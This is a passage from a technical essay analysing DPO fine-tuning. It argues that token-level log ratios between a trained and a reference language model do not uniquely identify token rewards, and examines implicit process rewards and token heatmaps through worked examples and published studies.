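Rafailov and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that, for any reference model and any $\beta>0$, every class of token rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model contains a member of the form $\beta\log\pi-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They summarize this as token-level DPO being able to parameterize any dense reward function, meaning any reward spread over the tokens. The summary holds for every class but not for every individual reward. With the reference model and $\beta$ of the example, version 1 is not the log ratio of any language model. Even if readers' choices came from version 1, perfect DPO training would return −0.336 for the first B, where version 1 has zero.

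If we take the log ratio as the reward, the soft values computed from it are zero at every prefix, as the condition requires, because each token's reward already includes its effect on the prospects for the rest of the response. Under the soft objective, choosing each token by its own reward therefore does as well as planning the whole response.

The same observation appears in work on inferring rewards from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a fixed policy, any function of the state can serve as the value function, and each choice determines exactly one reward. Their setting includes discounting and replaces the reference model with a bonus for varied behaviour. They note that methods that assume a constant value function tacitly assume a short-sighted agent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification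 and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the log policy with zero continuation value as a trivial solution that exists for any observed behaviour before the analyst adds a normalization.

The word "trivial" seems fair, because every language model is exactly optimal for its own log ratio, however it was trained. Whether that log ratio is also the soft advantage of the reward behind people's choices depends on how well training reproduced those choices.

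### The free offset in the logits

A language model computes its next-token probabilities by exponentiating raw scores called logits, $z(s,a)$, and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit at one prefix therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues remark that the potential is this free parameter in the logits.

The remark depends on reading the logits as action values. In their derivation the action value, or Q-value, is

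$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)+V(s'),$$

and $\beta z(s,a)$ plays its part. Given the logits at every prefix, we can compute $V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{z(s,a)}$ and solve for $r$. They also prove that Q-values and token rewards correspond one to one in the token process.

Adding a constant $c$ to all the logits at prefix $s$ raises the Q-values there and $V(s)$ by $\beta c$. The reward of every possible next token then rises by $\beta c$, and the reward of the token leading into $s$ falls by $\beta c$. This is a potential shift with $\Phi(s)=-\beta c$, so the remark is correct for rewards computed from Q-values.

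In the example, suppose the logits are the logarithms of the trained model's probabilities. Every soft value is then zero, and the rewards computed from the Q-values are the log ratios. Lowering both logits after B by 0.588 changes the reward of A there from 0.588 to zero, that of the second B from −1.609 to −2.197, and that of the first B from −0.336 to +0.251. Then lowering both logits at the prompt by 0.251 gives version 1. Neither shift changes the model's output probabilities.

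The offset does not change the log ratio, which uses probabilities, because it cancels out of them, so the reward in Theorem 1 is the same for any offset. Despite the one-to-one correspondence, a trained model's behaviour fixes its Q-values only up to the offsets, and the DPO loss does not depend on the offsets either. Rewards computed from raw logits therefore need a separate justification for their offsets.

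### Zero is not a neutral value

It is tempting to read a positive log ratio as "better than average", but the average in question is exponential, and ordinary averages of log ratios are not zero. Rafailov and colleagues note that over the reference model's own choices at a prefix, the mean log ratio is

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big),$$

which is negative whenever the two models differ. Over the trained model's choices, the mean is $+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is positive. After B in the example, the two means are −0.511 and +0.368. Ordinary advantages, by contrast, average to zero over the choices of the policy they describe.

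They used the negative mean to explain why DPO often makes the preferred responses less probable as well as the rejected ones. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. Those responses are then typical of the reference model's output, so their log ratios have to fall on average as the trained model moves away from the reference. In their summarization experiment, the log ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them widened. Without the preliminary fine-tuning, the log ratios of preferred summaries stayed above zero. A negative log ratio on a word in a preferred response is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the word.

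### Dependence on the reference model and β

The soft value averages over the reference model's completions, so changing the reference model changes the token values even if people's preferences stay the same. Changing $\beta$, which controls how much the best completions dominate the average, also changes them. The table gives the log ratios of an exactly optimal model in the two-token example, where each first token always has a reference probability of one half.

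| Reference probability of B after B | $\beta$ | First A | First B | A after B | Second B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.251 | −0.336 | +0.588 | −1.609 |
| 0.01 | 1 | +0.004 | −0.004 | +0.009 | −2.188 |
| 0.99 | 1 | +0.580 | −1.540 | +2.120 | −0.077 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.365 | −0.446 | +0.811 | −1.386 |

In every row, the same readers prefer BA to BB nine times out of ten. If the reference model almost never repeats B, the second B gets nearly all of the penalty and the first gets very little. If the reference model almost always repeats B, the first B already makes the second almost certain, so the second gets only −0.077.

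Raising $\beta$ to 2 shifts some blame from the second B to the first. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the soft value approaches the plain average over reference completions, and the two Bs get −0.549 and −1.099. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the soft value approaches the value of the best available completion. One good completion after the first B is then enough to keep the soft value from falling, so the first B gets zero and the second gets the full −2.197. In this example, that limit is version 1.

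These changes apply only if the developer trains a new model for each setting. Swapping the reference model only when computing the log ratios causes a larger error. For example, the model in the first row repeats B with probability 0.1. If we compare it with a reference model that repeats B with probability 0.01, the second B gets $\ln(0.1/0.01)=+2.303$ and A after B gets −0.095. These values satisfy the normalization condition for the new reference model, but they are outside the original equivalence class and imply that BA beats BB only 8 per cent of the time.

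Companies seldom release every intermediate version of a model, so it is tempting to substitute a related model for the true reference. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, measured the effect of this substitution in a setting where they knew the true reference. They trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on puzzle games, sampled 128 attempts for each of 64 starting positions, and used average log ratios to select one attempt per position. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable effects, using the true reference selected a successful attempt every time. Using the related base model improved on random selection by only 4.1 points, and blending it with the trained model closed about 60 per cent of the gap to the true reference. In FrozenLake, where an intended move succeeds with probability 0.8, all three references helped about equally.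 The experiment tested selection among whole attempts, and scores for single tokens could easily be more sensitive to the choice of reference.

### Partial sums and implicit process rewards

The log ratios from the start of a response to prefix $s$ add up to the rewards so far plus $V(s)-V(x)$. If the whole reward comes with the last token, as in the classical pipeline, the rewards so far are zero and the partial sum is the change in soft value since the prompt.

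Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, made this the basis of a method for scoring the steps of a mathematical solution. A process reward model normally needs a label for every step, either from people or from many sampled continuations. They proposed to train on final outcomes alone and read off the steps afterwards. Their Proposition 3.1 starts by defining a response's score as

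$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

If $q_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ log ratios, then

$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The proof works backwards from the last token. The result also follows from the normalization condition, which makes the exponential of the sum of the remaining log ratios, with that sum first divided by $\beta$, average to one over reference completions. Averaging the exponential of the total therefore leaves only the factor from the tokens already written. After the first B in the example, the two possible totals are +0.251 and −1.946. Their exponentials, 9/7 and 1/7, average 5/7, and the logarithm of that is −0.336, the partial sum at B.

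The proposition assumes that both models generate text token by token with probabilities that sum to one, and that a response's score is the log ratio of its probabilities under the two models. The reference model must also be able to produce whatever the trained model produces. The proposition holds for any training loss, which is why Yuan and colleagues present it as broader than the result for DPO. But it would also hold for a model with random weights. It relates partial sums to the model's own final scores and does not establish whether those scores track correctness.

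$q_t$ is also not an expected outcome in the usual sense, although they describe it as an exact expectation. Their Proposition 3.2 places it between the ordinary average of the final scores and the maximum. If the scores stay fixed, it approaches the average for very large $\beta$ and the maximum for very small $\beta$. They argue that labels from sampled continuations err in both directions, since averages underrate a step when the sampling model is weak and maxima overrate it. A value in between could then be more accurate, but it isn't guaranteed to be closer to the correct value than both the average and the maximum.

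The sums are also hard to read as probabilities of success. In one version of the method, Yuan and colleagues fit the logistic function of a response's total score to a correct or incorrect label. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time and every correct solution has the same score. Because $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ averages to one over responses sampled from the reference model, that score is at most $\beta\ln(1/0.9)$. With their $\beta=0.05$, this limit is about 0.005, so the logistic function gives a correct solution at most a 50.1 per cent chance of being correct. DPO avoids this problem because it uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt.

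### How well implicit process rewards work

Yuan and colleagues trained their scorers on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions each. Three other models then wrote several solutions to each test problem, and the scorer selected the one whose worst step had the highest score. The DPO version selected a correct solution 50.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.8 per cent for their implementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations. The Math-Shepherd implementation also took about 39 times as much computation to develop as the correct-or-incorrect version of their method.

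That is a good result for selecting solutions, but it is much weaker evidence about the values of individual steps. In another of their experiments, removing the reference model did not hurt selection, either during training or afterwards. They justify the removal by treating it as a switch to a uniform reference model, and such a switch can move blame between tokens as drastically as in the table above. If selection works equally well after that, it doesn't depend on the particular token values that the proposition describes.

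Later studies have found the partial sums less dependable on long reasoning. *LaSeR* (2025) plots them for 32 solutions that a reasoning model wrote for one competition problem, and all 32 sums rise as the text gets longer. Longer solutions end with higher scores, even though wrong solutions tend to be longer. This rise is expected mathematically. When the trained model generates the text itself, as it did here, the expected log ratio is never negative at any prefix, so the running sum tends to rise whether or not the reasoning is good.

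Results are mixed for agents, which use tools and act over many steps. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to choose among five attempts at tasks such as web shopping and text games. The implicit model raised the overall score from 52.7 for a single greedy attempt to 54.7, while a model trained explicitly on step values from tree search raised it to 61.5. On simulated science experiments, the implicit model scored 35.4, which was worse than the 48.5 without selection.

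Oh and colleagues report better results, using models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Agents also complicate the theory, because a customer's reply or a tool's output is random. The log ratio is then

$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s),$$

which is still the soft advantage. But the sum over a run no longer telescopes, since the soft value after a reply can differ from its expectation. Adding up log ratios leaves out the agent's good or bad luck with its surroundings, and no longer recovers differences in total reward. As a score for decisions that may even be an improvement. When they selected among eight attempts, average success across four benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 38.8 per cent for one model and from 54.7 to 62.1 for another. They picked the best way of combining token values for each task, which flatters the method, though they found that a single fixed rule still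 beat the alternatives. They also had to assume that the public models were close to optimal for their training objective, and concede that this is hardly testable from outside.

Finding the faulty step in a solution tests credit assignment more directly than choosing among complete solutions, which can overstate a model's ability to locate errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) shows this with solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. Every open process reward model it tested, except the two released with the paper, caught fewer than half of them.

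In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on selecting solutions and on locating the first error. They kept the log ratio but changed the training target, so that the partial sum at every prefix, divided by the prefix's length, had to predict whether the solution would end correctly. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, average accuracy in selecting solutions rose only from 25.1 per cent with Yuan and colleagues' method to 28.1 per cent with theirs. On ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the first error, the $F_1$ score, which combines two accuracy rates, rose from 25.4 to 39.1. With 8 billion parameters, the gain on ProcessBench was smaller, from 42.2 to 45.6, and selection barely changed. The benchmark's solutions differ in format from the training data, so some of the gap may reflect poor transfer to unfamiliar text.

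Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness to training that constrains only the sum of the log ratios, so many allocations across tokens fit the same outcomes. This explanation would fail if the training data included outcomes for every possible response, because the normalization condition would then leave only one allocation for a given reference model and $\beta$. But their training set had just one correct and one incorrect solution per problem.

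## Why a few compared responses do not fix the log ratio either

The log ratio is unique only if we know the preference probability for every pair of complete responses to a prompt. Real datasets contain far less information. Zhao and colleagues, for example, sampled five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and kept only the best and the worst, leaving one comparison per prompt. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect many practical datasets to have one label per pair, or at most a few.

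With only a few compared responses, many different language models reach the same loss, and they can differ in which tokens they credit. This ambiguity shrinks as people compare more responses, unlike the ambiguity from potential shifts.

### One comparison and two maps

In the earlier two-token language, with $\beta=1$ and the same uniform reference model, suppose people compare only AA and BB, and AA wins nine times in ten. The DPO loss is then lowest when AA's log ratio exceeds BB's by $\ln 9=2.197$.

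Policy 1 picks A as the first token with probability 0.9 and picks the second token at random. Policy 2 picks the first token at random, then follows an A with another A with probability 0.9 and a B with another B with probability 0.1. Under both policies AA has probability 0.45 and BB has 0.05, so the log ratios of the two responses are

$$\ln\frac{0.45}{0.25}=+0.588,\qquad \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}=-1.609.$$

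The two policies have the same loss but assign different log ratios to the tokens. Under policy 1, the first token of AA and of BB has the whole log ratio of its response, and the second token has zero. Under policy 2, it is the other way round.

The policies assign different probabilities to the responses that nobody compared. Policy 1 gives AB a probability of 0.45 and BA 0.05, and policy 2 swaps these numbers. Policy 1 therefore implies that AB beats BA 90 per cent of the time, and policy 2 implies 10 per cent. The two policies belong to different equivalence classes, and comparing AB with BA would tell them apart.

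A single comparison doesn't even fix the log ratios of the two responses in it. When readers disliked only the repeated B, the optimal model gave AA a log ratio of +0.251 and BB a log ratio of −1.946. These also differ by 2.197, so the model has the same loss as policies 1 and 2.

### What the loss leaves free

The comparison imposes one condition on the model, $\pi(\text{AA})=9\,\pi(\text{BB})$. A model over $L$ possible responses has $L-1$ free probabilities, because the probabilities must sum to one. If comparisons link $k$ responses into one connected group, they fix $k-1$ independent ratios between their probabilities, so one pair fixes one ratio, however long the responses are.

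Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that, under certain conditions, infinitely many models minimize such a loss while placing probability on responses outside the data. They also trained a recurrent network on a single comparison between two paths in a small tree that resembles text generation, with three possible actions at each step. DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data and made both compared paths less probable.

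Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. In their example, the preferred response starts at 0.02 and the rejected one at 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the first is 20 times as probable as the second. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and both are increases. So do 0.004 and 0.0002, which are both decreases. (Their own second pair, 0.001 and 0.0002, has a ratio of only 5 and seems to be a slip.)

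The main limit on how the log ratio can divide among a response's tokens is that no probability can exceed one, so a token's log ratio is at most $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)$. If the reference model gives a token probability 0.99, its log ratio can rise to only about $0.01\beta$, though it can fall without limit. Within that limit, we can lower one token's probability and raise another's so that their product stays the same. The probabilities of the other tokens at those prefixes change to compensate, but those tokens appear in no compared response, so the loss doesn't change. Where the two responses diverge after a shared prefix, the probabilities of their next tokens must also sum to at most one.

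The problem is worse when each pair has only one label. If AA wins its only comparison with BB, the observed win rate is 100 per cent, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their log ratios grows. Fisch and colleagues analysed pairs that have no responses in common, with a separate parameter for each response. They proved that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of all rejected responses go to zero and the probabilities of the preferred responses stay above zero. The model can then put nearly all its probability on responses that are not in the training data. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but not whether it does.

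A low loss still provides some guarantee. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a trained model's accuracy by how often it gives the preferred response higher odds against the other response than the reference model does. The paper proves that, for pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss. On the comparison of AA with BB, policies 1 and 2 both reach the maximum accuracy of 90 per cent.

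### Remedies that fix responses but not tokens

If the log probabilities of both responses move by the same amount, the DPO loss stays the same. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this problem *likelihood underdetermination*. It splits the loss into a part that depends on the labels and a regularizer that doesn't. If the regularizer runs over all possible responses, it holds the model close to the reference. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it constrains only the difference between the two responses' log probabilities.

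They prove that restoring the full regularizer removes the ambiguity, provided an optimal solution exists. Every unlabelled response then has the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. This would exclude both policy 1 and policy 2, because each raises the probability of one of AB and BA and lowers that of the other. But the equal ratios come from the regularizer, since AB and BA have no labels.

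The full regularizer takes too much computation, so their practical method uses only the combined probability of all unlabelled responses. That probability is 0.5 under both policies, so the method can't distinguish them. Asadi and colleagues' remedy, which adds a constraint on the probabilities of the two compared responses, can't distinguish them either. Any loss that depends on the model only through the probabilities of the compared responses treats policies 1 and 2 alike, even if it fixes those probabilities exactly.

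### Pairs that share a beginning

Comparisons give more information about single tokens when the two responses begin the same way. Suppose people compare BA with BB instead, and BA wins nine times in ten. The first B contributes the same amount to both log ratios and cancels, so the comparison gives no information about it. Minimizing the loss then requires A to be nine times as probable as B after a first B, so their probabilities must be 0.9 and 0.1 and their log ratios +0.588 and −1.609. Complete comparisons gave the same values when readers disliked only the repetition.

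The result is this exact because the language has only two tokens and the responses end right after they separate. With a larger vocabulary, the loss would fix only the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, and other tokens could take up any amount of probability. If the responses continue after they separate, as in the Australian capital example, the loss again constrains only a sum over several tokens.

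In practice, most of the change will probably still fall on the city names, because the gradient on a token's logits shrinks as its probability approaches one. A model that has written "The capital is Sydney" is already almost certain to write a full stop, so training has little direct effect on the full stop and much more on the city, which was less certain.

The gradients cancel exactly on the tokens that come before the responses diverge. *TAB-PO* (2026) points this out for structured outputs in which the preferred and rejected versions are nearly identical. If the model gives a correct shared token too little probability, the pair provides no direct signal to raise it. The shared tokens' probabilities can still change, because they depend on the same network weights as those of the later tokens. Any nonzero log ratio a shared token gets from training on such a pair is therefore a side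 effect of changes to the later tokens' probabilities.

### What decides the split

The table shows four models that fit the comparison of AA with BB equally well. Training ends with one model, so something other than the comparisons selects the token values.

| Model | First A | Second A | First B | Second B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | +0.588 | 0 | −1.609 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0 | +0.588 | 0 | −1.609 |
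| Lookup table, gradient descent | +0.478 | +0.256 | −0.949 | −0.515 |
| Same probabilities at both positions | +0.405 | +0.405 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The third model is a lookup table with a separate logit for each token after each prefix. It starts at the reference model and takes very small gradient steps until the log ratios differ by 2.197. The first token gets 65 per cent of this difference because both responses pass through the prompt, where their gradients reinforce each other, while only one response passes through each later prefix. The fourth model, with the same readers, ignores the prefix and uses the same two probabilities at both positions, so both tokens of a response must have the same value.

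How the penalty is split also depends on the optimizer. At the first step of plain gradient descent, the second B in the lookup table gets one third of BB's penalty. With Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter, it gets half. With plain gradient descent and a single label, the second B's share rises from one third towards one half during training, so the split also depends on when the developer stops.

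The initial model influences where a DPO update moves probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the update can move probability to a response outside the pair, particularly one that was already probable. In its experiment, the rejected responses became less probable, but both the preferred responses and an output outside the pairs became more probable.

Real networks share parameters between tokens in more complicated ways than the fourth model does. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the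 probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

They trace this to the last layer, which stores a vector for each token and computes the token's logit from how well that vector matches the network's internal state. Training moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any other token whose vector points in that direction gains probability, and if the two compared tokens have similar vectors, the gain can go to a word with the opposite meaning. The preferred response then has a negative log ratio, even though it has only one token and there is no credit to divide between positions.

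The split of credit among tokens is still not random, because thousands of comparisons on other prompts train the same weights. If readers penalize false dates everywhere, a network that represents false dates consistently may learn to lower their probability in new answers, which could assign the blame to the right tokens. This relies on the assumption that what held for other prompts also holds here, and the network's architecture determines which prompts and tokens count as similar.

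### Reliance on particular tokens

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what kind of similarity this is. They compared two reward models with the same starting language model, comparisons and loss. The explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit model uses DPO's log ratio as its score.

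In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and wrote four preferred answers that agree and four rejected ones that disagree. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers without changing their meaning. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right only about 2 per cent of the time, averaged over four language models and three random seeds. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the implicit models had nearly reversed the preference on the new wording.

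Their analysis of the gradients explains how this can happen. Training on a preferred response raises the log ratio of another response where the two use the same tokens in similar contexts. It can lower that ratio where the contexts are similar but the tokens differ, because raising one token's probability takes probability from the alternatives. For example, training on "I agree" can reduce the score of "Yes, I do", even though they mean the same thing. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, they prove that an implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50 per cent throughout training.

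The effect was smaller on ordinary data. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, and obtained these average accuracies:

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

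The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so relying on particular tokens isn't a disadvantage everywhere. Razin and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. When the task was to find a route through a network that visits each point exactly once, implicit models recognized correct routes with 99.3 per cent accuracy but couldn't produce any.

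These experiments measured the ranking of complete responses, not the accuracy of single token values. But in the controlled experiment, the sums of the token log ratios were mostly in the wrong order once the wording changed, so a word's log ratio may depend heavily on whether that exact word appeared in preferred training responses, even when readers care only about its meaning.

### Changes during training

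Zhao and colleagues measured how token values change during a DPO run. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 examples and tracked 200 diagnostic examples across 15 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they ranked the tokens by absolute log ratio. The top 20 per cent early in training and the top 20 per cent at the end shared 56 per cent of their tokens, compared with about 20 per cent expected for two random selections of that size.

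In a separate run, they tracked the credits that their own method, Se-DPO, learns as token weights. These credits changed more than the log ratios of ordinary DPO did. The early credits had a correlation of 0.493 with the final ones, and the top fifths overlapped by only 33.6 per cent.

They also computed how much each token's log ratio varied over the second half of the checkpoints. This variance had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. They interpret the variance as noise in the estimate of the token's true reward. Part of the correlation may arise simply because a nearly certain token gets small gradients and its log ratio has little room to rise. The correlation was also weaker for tokens with large log ratios, the ones a reader of a heatmap would notice, than for tokens with small ones.

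Token values can drift within a run even when the data identify them, so drift alone doesn't prove that the data fail to do so. Every log ratio starts at zero and has to move, and the relative importance of the tokens can change a great deal along the way. Suppose we train the lookup table on all six pairs of responses in the example where readers dislike only the repeated B, which makes the final values unique. After the first gradient step, the two Bs of BB have equal penalties, but by the end of training the second B's penalty is almost five times the first's.

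A better test would be to train the same model several times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and check whether runs with equal loss give equal token values. No published study seems to have done this for DPO. Researchers repeat DPO training with different seeds, but they compare overall performance. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), for example, reports five runs in which DPO raised one quality score by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs. Runs with similar overall scores could still give individual tokens different values.

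If runs with different seeds produced different token values, that would show that the comparisons and the loss don't determine those values. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the runs would share an architecture, an optimizer and usually the starting weights, which could lead every run to the same values even if the comparisons allow many others. Changing the architecture or the optimizer as well would make the test stricter.

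## What a token heatmap of log ratios can and cannot show

A token heatmap shows a response with each token coloured according to a number. To make one from a DPO-trained model, an analyst runs a finished response through that model and its reference model, then colours each token by the log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it. Neither model has to have written the response, so the analyst can use text from any source, including text with errors added by hand.

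### Published heatmaps

The best-known examples come from Rafailov and colleagues. Besides the job-offer summary with its false salary and job level, they show two more Reddit summaries with planted errors. One adds a "busted knee" to a post about shin splints, and the other adds an "iPhone" to a question about video cameras. They report that the model picked out the planted words in all three and gave the correct summary the higher total.

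There are only three examples, and the researchers knew where the errors were before they looked. Part of the visual effect is also automatic, because every word before the first edit has the same prefix in both versions and therefore the same log ratio. In the job-offer summary, this applies to everything up to "was offered", more than a third of the text. Even so, *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of models that write database queries, cites this work as evidence that DPO can distribute reward to key tokens.

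Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a less favorable heatmap in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. They used DPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to train a model to prefer correct solutions. In both the correct and the incorrect solution, its log ratios were high on line breaks but not on key numbers such as "$7", "$133" and the erroneous "$135". Their own token scorer, Q-RM, did penalize "$135". They argue that a token's high probability doesn't necessarily mean a high reward, and that the reference model can introduce outliers.

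Potential shifts don't explain this map, because for a given reference model and $\beta$, a perfectly trained model has only one possible log ratio for each token. A wrong number that spoils the answer should get a strongly negative log ratio unless the reference model was already nearly certain to write it. A weak value on "$135" therefore suggests that the earlier text had made the error nearly inevitable, or that the model hadn't learned to detect it. The values on the line breaks may reflect formatting differences in the training data. Nine models of very different strength wrote the training solutions, and if the stronger ones put each step on its own line, a line break did predict a correct answer.

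Despite the noisy map, the sums of the log ratios beat Q-RM in all four categories of RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher. On reasoning, for example, they scored 84.67 per cent to Q-RM's 82.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest that noisy maps like the GSM8K one reflect an early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens by log ratio becomes more stable during a run. That is possible, but the ranking could also become stable with line breaks ranked highest.

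The map in the third published case shows very little. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that asks for five numbers in descending order and then for the first of them. DPO's values were nearly uniform, though a few wrong tokens, such as "13", had lower ones. The paper's own variant, DPO-BMC, gave higher values to "descending order" and lower ones to the errors. But DPO-BMC trains on pairs in which another language model has corrected only the faulty parts of the losing response, and its loss gives extra weight to the tokens that differ. The sharper contrast on such tokens is partly a direct result of those weights.

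### Testing what a reader might conclude

A small example can test the usual conclusions. Suppose a reference model starts one answer in ten with "Fun fact:", and 80 per cent of the claims after this opening are false. All its other answers are true. Readers object only to falsehoods, so an answer with a false claim has a total of −2 and every other answer has a total of zero. Let $\beta=1$, and count the opening and the claim as one token each. The table shows the log ratios of a perfectly trained model beside two other members of the same equivalence class.

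| Token | Log ratio | Penalty on the claim | Penalty on the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fun fact:" | −1.105 | 0 | −2 |
| False claim after it | −0.823 | −2 | 0 |
| True claim after it | +1.177 | 0 | +2 |
| Any other answer, as a whole | +0.072 | 0 | 0 |

Preference data don't support the conclusion "this token earned this reward". The opening has −1.105 on the heatmap but zero or −2 in the other columns, and all three columns predict the same choices by readers. Nor do preference data support conclusions about the pattern of a whole map. The tokens of a single response can have any rewards without changing the preferences, so the class includes rewards that match any given pattern and rewards that reverse it.

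The opening also carries part of the penalty for a later error, as the first B did in the two-token language. Its log ratio of −1.105 reflects the risk that a falsehood will follow, which leaves only −0.823 for the false claim itself. The opening has the same log ratio when the claim is true, so a heatmap of that answer would show a strongly negative opening in a text with no errors.

It is much safer to conclude from a positive value that the trained model gives this token more probability than the reference model does, because that is true by definition. This conclusion requires no assumption about readers or about how well training went, and a potential shift can't affect it because it isn't a claim about reward. In the example, the trained model begins 3.3 per cent of answers with "Fun fact:", compared with 10 per cent for the reference model. But the colour shows only the ratio, so a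 rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 looks the same as a rise from 0.09 to 0.9.

A change in probability also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. Jiang and colleagues treat a low value on a wrong token as a success, because the model has detected the error. Ji and Wan instead flag high values in rejected responses, which they read as excessive confidence in low-quality text. On their reading, such a value counts against the word, but a reader who treats log ratios as rewards would count it in the word's favour. The two models' probabilities can't show which reading is right.

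The strongest claim that the colour of a single token can support is that the token changed the soft value of the response by the amount shown. For a perfectly trained model, this claim is correct whichever member of the class is the true reward, provided that the soft value includes both the rewards so far and those still to come.

The number is still specific to one reference model and one $\beta$. The claim also fails if training stopped short of the optimum or the data didn't fully determine the model. An analyst can't rule out these failures by sampling completions and scoring them with the DPO model, because any model's partial sums agree with its own final scores. The analyst would need scores from another source, such as whether the final answer is correct.

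Readers often compare phrases or sentences instead of tokens. Adding up the values over a span does remove some of the ambiguity, since the potentials inside the span cancel. Those at its ends remain. If the span starts after prefix $s$ and ends at prefix $u$, a potential shift changes its sum by

$$\Phi(u)-\Phi(s).$$

Which of two spans is worse therefore depends on the potentials at both ends of each span. On the heatmap, the opening is worse than the false claim (−1.105 versus −0.823). Putting the penalty on the claim reverses the order.

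Colours within a span can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues grouped the differing tokens of losing responses into spans and examined their model's probabilities for those tokens during DPO training. The first token of a wrong span usually had a low probability and the later ones much higher ones, since they follow naturally from the start of the mistake. The first fragment of a wrong name that spans several tokens will therefore probably take most of the penalty, because the rest is nearly certain under both models. Adding up the fragments' log ratios gives the name a single value, though that value still depends on the potentials before and after the name.

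The only reward comparison that avoids this problem is the difference in total reward between two continuations of the same prefix, where both run to the end of the response. After "Fun fact:", for example, the true claim's total is 2 higher than the false claim's in every column of the table. When a heatmap shows an original text and an edited version, the analyst can add up each version's values from the first changed token to the end. The difference between these sums equals the difference between the two versions' totals, which is what the preference comparisons constrain.

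Even this number is only the trained model's estimate. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Jiang and colleagues found that DPO gave the preferred response the higher total 72.19 per cent of the time. So for more than a quarter of the pairs, even the sign of the difference did not match the label.

### Words after an edit

An edit changes the prefix of every later word, and preference data never identify the difference in reward between tokens after different prefixes. Comparing a later word's log ratio in the original and edited texts therefore doesn't show whether the edit changed that word's reward. In the two-token language, for example, A has a log ratio of +0.588 after B and zero after A, but this doesn't show that A's reward is higher after B.

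In the job-offer summary, the colours of the words after the false salary barely changed until "management position". Rafailov and colleagues saw this as a promising sign of "stitching", the ability to combine parts of different training examples in new ways. But the steady colours on "Have no leverage" show only that the trained model had moved away from the reference model by similar amounts after both salaries. They don't show that the words have the same reward in both texts, and a change of colour wouldn't have shown that the words had become worse.

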